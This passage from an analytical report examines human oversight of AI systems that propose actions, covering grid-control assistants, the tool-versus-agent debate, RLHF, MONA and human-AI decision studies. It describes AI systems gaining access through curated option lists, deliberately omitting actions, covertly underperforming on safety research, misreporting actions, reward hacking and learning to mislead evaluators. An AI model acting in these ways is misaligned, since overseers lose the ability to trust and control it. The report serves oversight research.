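Offering a choice at every step doesn't solve this problem either. A user might choose which rows to copy, then a file name, then a recipient, and never see an option that looks dangerous.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. If the agent creates a file from three others, the new file inherits the history of all three. Before an important action, the monitor compares that history with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It uses a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own description of them, which can be inaccurate. For example, Zhou and colleagues saw an agent report clicking on July 4 when its screenshot showed July 9.

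The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of what had accumulated. When they let it block actions without asking anyone, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. When part of the record was missing, blocking every "unknown" cut completion of legitimate tasks to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. This seems a better use of the user's attention than asking about every email.

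### Consumer agents

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, mostly rely on the user's permission. They can suggest next steps or carry them out. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they ask for approval before sensitive actions. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users decide what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

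Purchases have a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. Steele adds that OpenAI eventually wants the agents to have more control.

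In that final step, the user chooses only which card to use. People can compare products with ChatGPT earlier, but someone who simply asks for the cheapest sparkling water could still approve one product without learning that others cost the same. To let the user choose the product too, the agent could show the two or three best matches and their differences just before the scan that confirms who is paying, at least when the matches are about equally good.

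## Actions left off the list and scores that serve the wrong aim

An operator can do no better than the best action available to choose. If S is the set of available actions and v(a) is the true value of action *a*, then

v(chosen action) ≤ the highest v(a) in S.

Suppose the best switching action on the grid has a true value of 90, the best one on the list has 65, and the operator picks one worth 60. The operator's mistake loses 5 points, and leaving the best action off the list loses 25. Better training or a clearer screen can recover only the 5 points, and a study that compares the operator's choice with the other listed actions won't detect the 25-point loss.

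A lenient set raises the limit because the operator can add an action. But operators can add only actions they think of, and few people could name the best of a million layouts.

### A list where every action widens the system's access

Suppose a grid company asks its AI system how to reduce overloads next winter and gets this list.

| Candidate action | Score |
|---|---|
| Let the system carry out routine switching without approval | 80 |
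| Connect it to the neighbouring company's control room | 77 |
| Let it adjust power station output directly | 74 |
| Give it the repair crews' schedules and messages | 56 |

Each proposal is reasonable, and the last would give the system the crews' locations. But whichever one the manager picks, the system gains access. The list leaves out hiring another planner, reinforcing the line and changing nothing. After several years of such lists, the system could control much of the grid, even though a person had approved every step.

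An AI can produce a list like this without a hidden motive. The short essay *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes good use of whatever resources the AI's controller has, including the AI itself. An AI that honestly searches for the best plan may therefore keep recommending that its controller use it more.

The company could compare the list with all the actions the system considered. If only a fifth of those actions widen the system's access, four drawn at random would all widen it about once in 600 draws. A list of four that all widen access would therefore be good evidence that the selection favours access, but it wouldn't show why, since more access might be the best way to reduce overloads.

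### Three ways to lose a good action

In an *honest omission*, the search never reaches the good action, or a limit set in advance excludes it. The AlphaZero grid assistant's fixed list of 2,000 switching actions is such a limit. With *biased scoring*, the system finds the action but a flaw in the score ranks it too low to appear. This happened to layouts whose remaining overload the power stations could have removed cheaply. (Scores that are too high by chance are a smaller worry here, since they don't keep pushing the same kind of action off the list.)

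In a *deliberate omission*, the system leaves an action off the list because of what the operator would do with it. This is only possible if predictions about the operator can affect the list. A tree search that sends its top five results straight to the screen cannot do this, but a language model that writes the list itself might. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that staff had seen it abandon working solutions.

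All three look the same to the operator, who just doesn't see the action. A log of the search can help to separate them.

| Cause | Is the action in the log? | Score in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Honest omission | Usually not | Usually none |
| Biased scoring | Yes | Too low |
| Deliberate omission | Perhaps | Possibly high, with no other reason for the action's absence |

Separate software has to keep this log, because the AI system's own account of the search may leave out the same actions as the list.

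### Is an AI safe if it only makes suggestions?

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made the best-known case for "tool AI", which proposes actions but never takes them. The Singularity Institute was a non-profit that worked on giving advanced AI safe goals. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had overlooked this simpler possibility.

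The part republished as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* uses Google Maps as its model of a tool. Google Maps scores several routes, displays the best and leaves the driving to the user. Such a tool first calculates which action would maximise some quantity P, then summarises the calculation for a person, including other actions with high values of P. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instructions for acting. The tool might still misread a question and rank the wrong action first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive users, because nothing in the program optimises what the user does next.

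He answered the obvious objections. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it. A tool that helped improve AI could stop after a fixed number of rounds. Someone who built an agent anyway in a race for power would probably also ignore theories about safe goals, so the world would need security measures to stop them.

The argument works well for the grid assistant, where one piece of code calculates the scores and another displays them. It works less well for a language model, because the same network may propose the actions, rate them and write the descriptions, and its developers have usually trained it on people's reactions to its answers. Those reactions are then part of what the training maximises, and Karnofsky's second step was meant to exclude them.

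*Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes a hypothetical AI that has to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Choosing between those descriptions is easy, but the choice is hard when a plan has a terrible consequence that its description doesn't mention or that nobody reading it would recognise.

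#### Can people judge the plans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied for the Singularity Institute, concentrated on that case. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and a player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't tell from reading it whether the protein will fold as predicted, so they would have to trust the answer.

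Yudkowsky thinks the problem remains even if the designer tells the system to propose only plans that people can understand, because the designer must then give it a measure of understanding to maximise. If the measure is how accurately the operator predicts the result, a plan that is certain to fail would score very well. Yudkowsky didn't deny that routing plans through a person might reduce the risk somewhat, but admitted to little progress in stating precisely what a person's approval adds.

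Human choice adds most where people can test a plan they can't understand. A grid operator doesn't need to know why a tree search rates action A highly if an independent simulator shows the resulting line loads. A laboratory can make a proposed protein and see whether it folds. Neither test helps with a plan whose effects take ten years to appear or can't be undone, such as a gradual handover of access. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for those plans, which may also be the ones where people most want a very capable adviser.

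#### Will competition remove the operator?

The writer Gwern accepts that tools might be safer but argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't stick with them. Part of the argument is that waiting for a person limits speed. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. The grid assistant needs three seconds. If the operator needs two minutes, making the software instantaneous would save about 2% of the total time, while removing the operator would make decisions 41 times faster.

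In "advanced chess", where people play with computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, people who weren't grandmasters won by picking among several moves that the software suggested, which is the arrangement this report describes. According to Gwern, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings.

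Gwern also expects agents to become more capable than tools, because agents can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can always refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

But "at least as well" here is measured by the agent's own definition of success. If that definition is wrong, the freedom to act also lets the system do more damage. This problem is easy to miss in chess, because everyone agrees on what winning is and both sides can see the whole board. A grid operator may know about a repair crew that isn't in the software's data, and has hours to choose a plan for tomorrow.

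Gwern's argument has held up well as a forecast about consumer software. *Aren't AIs just tools?, from the website If Anyone Builds It*, says that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, and personal agents that shop and send email are now on sale. It doesn't follow that grid companies or hospitals must do the same. Regulators can require a human operator there, and a rival can't win customers by breaking the rule. Gwern does show that the operator's role needs some such protection, since people will keep finding reasons to remove it.

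#### Separate services for proposing and evaluating

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more optimistic in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected the need for speed to exclude people from tactical decisions such as missile defence and financial trading, but argued that strategic decisions allow more time. He also argued that a system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options, and that even a hurried leader could scan them and choose by instinct.

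Drexler would divide the work of writing that menu among several services rather than give it to one all-purpose agent. One service would discuss the goal with people, and another would turn it into a technical specification. Others would generate designs, simulate them, score them and compare them with competing designs. None of these services would have the job of achieving results in the world. He thought several systems would collude to deceive people only under peculiar and fragile conditions.

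Drexler also says what the advice should aim at. Suppose action A would be worth 70 points, but the operator will accept it only half the time. Action B would be worth 60, and the operator will accept it 90% of the time. If a rejected action is worth nothing, a system that maximises results compares

0.5 × 70 = 35 with 0.9 × 60 = 54

and recommends B. It could also gain by making B sound better than it is, since that raises the 0.9. Drexler's alternative is to maximise the result *on condition that* the operator accepts. The system then compares 70 with 60 and recommends A. The chance of acceptance has dropped out, so persuasion no longer earns anything.

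This is an improvement, but a designer could easily get it wrong when learning from records. Suppose A is worth 90 in calm weather and 30 in storms, and sensible operators accept it only in calm weather. A then averages 90 in the records. A system that took this average as A's value would recommend A in a storm over an action worth 70 in any weather. The score has to estimate what A would do in the present case, regardless of who chose it, and simulating every action is the safest way to get that estimate.

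The separate services may also share a blind spot, particularly if they run on copies of the same model. Drexler's quick choice from a menu assumes that the options are "presumably excellent", which is in doubt. He did warn that if developers compete for users, the most popular adviser may be the one that gives the most appealing advice.

### Learning from what operators choose

A company can easily collect training data by recording which actions operators pick. It could reward the system whenever an operator picks one of its proposals, but the system would then learn which actions get chosen. Suppose action A clears the overload 80% of the time and action B 60%, but operators choose A in 30% of cases and B in 60% because B is easier to explain. The system is rewarded twice as often for proposing B, so training moves B up the list, and the scores will look accurate to anyone who checks them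 against operators' choices.

Developers have trained language models in a similar way for years. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each task, people judged outputs the model produced before and after training on the same set of 250 problems, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

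| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | General human preferences, as predicted by a model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Human judgements of similar answers, as predicted by a model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. After training, the programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

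Part of this result has since failed to replicate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code. One bug cut off some of the model's input, including about 35% of the programming prompts. They fixed the bugs and re-ran the experiment in the first row of the table with a newer model. This time, training greatly improved the model's real accuracy and did not teach it to mislead. They haven't re-run the other two rows, but it would be unwise to rely on any of the figures above.

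Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But they point out that the model in the original set-up couldn't learn to be right, so it naturally learned to be persuasive. A grid system without the crew schedule is in a similar position whenever the right answer depends on where the crews are.

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), shows why higher user satisfaction is poor evidence of better advice. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, an increase of 48%. But in the study's Marketplace test, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements) all became more common.

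### Approval-directed agents

Some researchers want to build people's ratings into the system. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Arbital's Abstract approval-direction* writes this as choosing the action *a* that maximises V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider the action good "upon reflection".

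An ordinary chess program picks the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one would pick the move its overseer thinks is best, so it can't play much better than the overseer can judge. Christiano accepts this limit and would raise it by giving the overseer better tools, including other AI systems. In return, errors should do less harm. An agent given a slightly wrong goal may resist correction, whereas Christiano expects an agent whose bored overseer rates actions carelessly to be merely half-hearted.

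One of Christiano's examples shows why choices from a list make bad ratings. An agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. The overseer should instead give the detour a rating such as 0.999 when the bridge is sound, because the detour takes only a few minutes longer. The detour's expected rating is then just over 0.999, higher than the 0.99 for driving across, so the agent takes the detour.

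An operator who picks one of five switching actions gives the first kind of rating, a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for each of the others. A system that learns only from those picks will favour the action most likely to be best, even when a slightly worse one would avoid a small risk of disaster. It would be better to ask the operator now and then to rate all five.

The proposal depends on predicting a careful judgement that nobody has made. If the training data are snap decisions by tired operators, the agent will learn to satisfy those snap judgements instead of the careful one.

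### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of present and future rewards, so the system can learn to take a step now because it makes later rewards easier to get. MONA trains each action *a* in state *s* only on

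r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action will help later on. The system still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first reward checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Ordinary training produced tests that were too easy, followed by bad programs that passed them. MONA's programs earned less reward but did better on high-quality tests that the model had never seen.
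- **Loan decisions.** The model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would raise the reward. After ordinary training, the decisions depended on nationality even though the monitor found no mention of it. With MONA they didn't, and the model scored about as well as anyone could without that information.
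- **A block-pushing game.** An agent had to push one block into a hole, but could earn more by interfering with the camera that watched the hole. It did the job properly under MONA, and cheated when the training looked far enough ahead.

These are small, artificial tests, and the two with language models had only two steps each. Within them the contrast is clear.

MONA stopped working when the approval came from outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used the result as the approval, and the dependence on nationality came back. This is awkward for a grid company, which has good reason to judge actions by simulating them. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose showing overseers a simulated outcome before they give a rating, to reduce flattery. Farquhar and colleagues cite this proposal but would rather keep outcomes out of the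 approval and deal with flattery by other means. A company can still show simulations to the operator, but the risk arises when it trains the system on them across several steps.

MONA can reduce a system's performance. In a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as "Move 37", that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems whose strategies people can't follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

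The list of access requests is worrying because a system could shape today's list to influence later choices in its favor. MONA removes the reward for doing this, but it does not address a single persuasive but misleading description, because that takes only one step.

### Finding what the list left out

The easiest remedy is to let operators add actions, which a strict set would prevent. The system should run each addition through the same simulation as its own proposals, so that operators don't have to defend an unscored hunch against scored proposals. This works best when the system omitted an action because it lacked local knowledge. It helps little with good actions that no operator would think of, and under time pressure it may slow people down without improving the result.

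A second scorer can catch biased scores. Suppose two scorers each miss a serious fault in 10% of faulty actions. Both will miss it in only 1% if their errors are independent, but in 5% if the second misses half of what the first misses. A second scorer that uses different data and a different method is therefore more useful than another copy of the same model. It also has to rate actions that were left off the list, or it can only check that the listed ones are in a sensible order.

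The company should be reluctant to train the system on the second scorer's verdicts. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind the bacteria it can't kill. Such training would leave the faults that the scorer can't detect, making its later verdicts much less informative.

Auditors can draw a random sample from the log of rejected actions, simulate each one in full and ask experts about any that turn out better than every action on the list. If 1% of rejected actions are better than everything the operator saw, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. But if only ten in a million are better, samples of this size would almost certainly include none of them. The auditors would then do better to check the actions on which two scorers disagree most, and occasionally to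 run a very different search, since the log can't contain an action that the first search never reached. Because an audit happens after the operator has chosen, it mainly improves later lists.

None of these checks would reliably catch the list of access requests, because every action on it might deserve its score. The company could require that people who don't depend on the system for their daily work separately review any change to what it may see or control. It could also require every ordinary list to include at least one action that needs no new access.

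## Measuring whether the operator's choice improves the result

To find out whether it helps to have a person choose from a list of actions scored by an AI system, a company has to compare results with and without the person, and with and without the AI system. Asking the operators or counting how often they use the list won't show this.

### The comparison to make

A useful study needs at least three conditions:

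- the operator alone, with the tools the control room already has
- the AI system's top action, with nobody choosing
- the operator with the list

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), an article about the language people use for AI, recommends the same three-way comparison for medical tools. Many studies don't test the AI system alone, so their results can't show whether the operator adds anything to it. The omission is strange because this is usually the easiest condition to run. The software has already named its top action, so the researchers only have to check how good that action was.

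A fourth condition gives the operator the same actions in random order and without scores. If operators do just as well with this list, the benefit comes from finding the actions, and the ranking adds nothing. (Separating the effect of the order from that of the scores would take a fifth condition, with a sorted list that shows no scores.)

No operator should see the same overload twice, since they might remember it. Half the operators can handle overloads 1 to 100 alone and 101 to 200 with the list, while the other half do the reverse. The order of the conditions should vary too, which it didn't in the sepsis study.

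The cases should also resemble the mix that operators face in real work. Picking a case because the software does badly on it, as in the flight-planning study, is a good way to find over-reliance but can't show whether the software helps on average. The company should test operators alone before it introduces the list. After a year of using it, they may be out of practice and do worse without it, which would make the list look more helpful than it is.

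### An example with 200 decisions

Suppose 200 overloads each have one right action. Operators alone find it 140 times, and the AI system's top action is right 160 times. When operators choose from the AI system's rated list, they keep 150 of the 160 right top actions and replace the other 10 with wrong ones. They also correct 8 of the 40 wrong top actions. They therefore make 158 right decisions, 18 more than operators alone but 2 fewer than the AI system alone.

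Without the AI-alone condition, the result would look like a clear success. With it, the company learns that letting operators choose leads to two fewer right decisions in 200 than using the AI alone. The company may accept that loss to have someone accountable, but the result doesn't show complementarity.

The gap of two is also far too small to be sure about. The operators' results differed from the AI system's in 18 cases, 10 for the worse and 8 for the better, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 81% of the time. A study would need around 7,000 decisions to be likely to detect a true difference of one percentage point here. A company with 200 decisions can say little more than that the operators and the AI system did about equally well.

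Operators beat the AI system only if they correct more wrong top actions than they spoil right ones. Let *A* be the number of right top actions out of *N*, *u* the share of those that operators reject, and *c* the share of wrong ones that they correct. The condition is then

c × (N − A) > u × A, or c / u > A / (N − A).

With 160 right and 40 wrong, operators must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong top action as to reject a right one to improve the result. These operators correct 20% and reject 6.25%, a ratio of 3.2, which is too low. If the AI system were right 190 times out of 200, the required ratio would be 19. The same operators would then reject about 12 right actions and correct only 2 wrong ones, for a net loss of about 10 decisions. An operator whose judgement hasn't changed can therefore go from improving the result to worsening it just because the AI system got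 better, unless they learn to override it less often.

Testing operators with the unordered list without scores could show more than the average effect of adding scores and order. Suppose operators with this list make 150 correct decisions, 135 where the AI's top-rated action is right and 15 where it is wrong. With the scores and order added, they make 15 more correct decisions where the top-rated action is right and 7 fewer where it is wrong. That is a net gain of 8, but operators now catch fewer of the AI's errors, which matters if those errors are serious.

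### Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance

The two simplest measures are the over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong top actions that operators follow, and the under-reliance rate, which is the share of right top actions that they reject. If the AI's top action is wrong in 40 of 200 cases, and operators follow it in 32 of those 40 and reject it in 10 of the other 160, their over-reliance rate is 32/40, or 80%, and their under-reliance rate is 10/160, or about 6%.

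Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and point out that its main weakness is that it leaves out what the operator would have done without the advice. An operator who follows a wrong top-rated action may have given up a right answer, or may have been about to make the same mistake anyway.

In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed, the person therefore decided alone first, then saw the advice and could change their mind. Suppose the operators in the example had worked this way, and 140 of their first choices were right.

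| First choice | AI system's top action | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 118 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 1 |

Two more measures use only the middle rows, where either the operator's first choice or the AI's advice was right, but not both. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first choices that people correct when the advice is right, here 32/40 or 80%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first choices that they keep when the advice is wrong, here 7/20 or 35%. These operators usually accept correct advice, but they also usually abandon a right choice when the advice is wrong. If they had always picked correctly between their first choice and the advice, they would have got all 60 of these decisions right, and about 180 overall.

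A third approach, which only two of the 22 experiments used, counts how many first choices the advice corrected and how many it made wrong. Here the list turned 33 wrong choices into right ones and 15 right choices into wrong ones. The difference is the gain of 18, which doesn't show that the advice did harm in 15 cases.

Researchers also use different denominators to calculate over-reliance. In one set of formulas that Raees and Papangelis give, over-reliance is the number of correct first choices that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by the number of cases in which the person and the AI system initially disagreed. If the operators disagreed with the AI system in only the 60 cases in the middle rows, this gives 13/60, or 22%, for the same decisions that gave 80% above. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates from two papers should check both formulas first.

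The two-step method makes people commit to an answer first, which the review lists as one of the interventions that improve reliance. The results may therefore make reliance look better than it would be in a control room where the list appears from the start. The company could run both versions and compare the results. For a list of scored actions, researchers can apply the same breakdown to the points lost compared with the best available action.

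The published measures come from a narrow range of settings. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, mostly recruited online, and about a third used a simulated AI. The over-reliance rates they found are therefore a poor guide to what senior grid operators would do.

### The OrderRex trial

Hospital doctors place many *orders* for each patient, such as blood tests, scans and drugs. OrderRex suggests orders much as a shop suggests products that other customers bought. Developers at Stanford built it from the records of more than 74,000 patients between 2009 and 2014. It shows the ten orders most likely to come next, plus ten that are unusually common in similar cases, and updates both lists as the doctor works.

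Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020) tested OrderRex on 43 doctors in *OrderRex clinical user testing*. Each doctor treated the same five simulated patients, whose problems included bacterial meningitis and a blood clot in the lung. The patients got better or worse depending on the doctor's orders. Doctors had the usual search box and standard checklists in all five cases, and also had OrderRex's suggestions in three cases chosen at random.

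Four specialists in internal medicine, who had also designed the cases, scored every order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). They first scored separately, with only moderate agreement (an intraclass correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), and then discussed their differences until they agreed. But because they scored the orders and not the doctors, an antibiotic ordered at a given stage of a case should have earned the same score whether or not the doctor saw the suggestions.

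| Median per case | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per order | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.11 lower (0.42 lower to 0.20 higher) |
| Number of orders | 15 | 16 | 9% more (1% to 17% more) |
| Total score | 82 | 91 | 6% higher (1% to 12% higher) |
| Mouse clicks | 56 | 49 | 10% fewer (1% to 17% fewer) |
| Minutes | 5.7 | 6.35 | 5% longer (6% shorter to 19% longer) |

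The orders were about as appropriate with the suggestions as without them, and the interval is narrow enough that a large change in either direction is unlikely. The total score rose, but every order that scores above zero raises the total, even if it barely helps. Kumar and colleagues warn that an extra order per case could add considerably to costs across a health system.

Doctors used the suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases where they were available (98%). A doctor who took one suggestion and found another 15 orders by hand would still count as using the system, so the high figure is not necessarily a strong endorsement.

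Even if doctors had taken nearly all their orders from the list, that wouldn't show that the list improved care. OrderRex learned to predict what doctors order. If it predicts well, doctors will find the orders they already had in mind on the list. That saves them clicks, which is useful, but the patient gets the same treatment.

People also follow advice that makes their decisions worse. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell that far because clinicians followed the AI's advice, so a company that measured only how often people followed the advice would have counted those mistakes as successes.

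Users' opinions aren't a reliable measure of improvement either. In the OrderRex survey, 88% of the doctors agreed that the system would let them finish tasks more quickly, although they hadn't been measurably faster with it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people may have filled the time because the session was fixed at one hour, so the doctors could still be right that the system would save time on a real ward.

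The trial had no AI-alone condition. It could have had one if the researchers had placed, say, the top 16 suggestions automatically and scored them. A trial from 2024 by Goh and colleagues, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, shows how much that can matter. Fifty doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. With only those two groups, the natural conclusion would be that the model had little to offer. But the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. It had a lot to offer on these cases, and the doctors who could consult it got almost none of the benefit. (Someone had already examined these patients and written down the relevant facts, so the model's score says little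 about how it would do on a ward.)

### What the combined experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had all three conditions. It measures differences as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a slight correction for small samples. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as when an operator chooses from a list of candidate actions.

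People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The 158 right decisions in the example fit the same pattern.

When people had to decide between a fixed set of options, the combination of human and AI scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. When they had to create something, such as text or an image, it scored 0.19 above. The gain for creating could be chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Choosing a switching action from a list is a decision task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that combinations do better at creating because people can supply the idea and leave the routine work to the AI, whereas in most decision tasks both make the whole decision and only one answer can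 be used.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One of the studies discussed shows both results with the same screen design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
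|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. On the hotel reviews, people alone did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for knowing which advice to reject. If this explanation is right, operators may struggle to tell when to reject advice from a grid assistant that outperforms them. The explanation also fits the wildfire game, where players beat a stronger AI agent by only about 2%, and only because the system restricted their choices.

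Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed these results. A score beside an action isn't quite the same as a confidence level, but this finding is some reason to doubt that adding scores alone will make operators choose well.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, uses AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the results, and repeats this as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

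The second number is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. When the team removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20. The two intervals overlap, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 isn't good evidence that combinations have got worse. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model, from a different company, checked the figures from another 30 papers and found no errors.

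Comparing the combination with the better of person and AI is also slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is usually an overestimate. If person and AI are equally good and each result has an error of 0.2 standard deviations, the higher score will be too high by about 0.11 standard deviations on average. This bias nearly disappears when one is far ahead, as the AI often was, so it may explain part of the shortfall but probably not most of it.

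In the newer analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. Still, it suggests giving grid operators a narrower job than redoing the AI's choice from scratch. For example, the AI system could choose the action that best relieves the line, and the operator could check only for things the software has no data on, such as a repair crew. The operator would then have less reason to reject a correct action.

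A separate 2026 meta-analysis of doctors working with language models, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, found that the benefit depended on the task and remained very uncertain.

### When the law treats the score as the decision

When a choice has legal consequences for the people it affects, it matters whether a human really made it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions, for instance where a national law allows such decisions.

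SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons.

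The Court had two main reasons. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, it relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". It also wanted to close a gap in the right of people who have been refused to get meaningful information about how the automated decision works. If only the bank's decision counted, the bank would have to explain a calculation it had never seen, while the agency that knew the calculation would not have to explain it. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exception allowed the scoring anyway.

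So having a person at the end of the process does not make a decision human if that person nearly always does what the score implies. The ruling covers decisions about people that use their personal data, which could include a ranked list of job applicants but not a switching action on a power grid. It also sets no percentage, so it is unclear whether a court would find that the operators in the example of 200 decisions, who took the top action 182 times (91%), drew strongly on the scores.

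The overall percentage of decisions that depart from the score could be the wrong measure in any case, because it can be high even when the operator almost never overrides a poor score. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 applications. It refuses 150 of the 800 applicants with good scores for reasons of its own, and lends to two of the 200 with poor scores. Applicants with poor scores, whom the law is meant to protect, are refused 99% of the time, even though the bank departs from the score in about 15% of all cases and so appears to exercise independent judgement.

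Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article treats as a particular concern for systems that give recommendations for human decisions.

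The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A grid assistant would therefore fall under Article 14 if it counts as a safety component.

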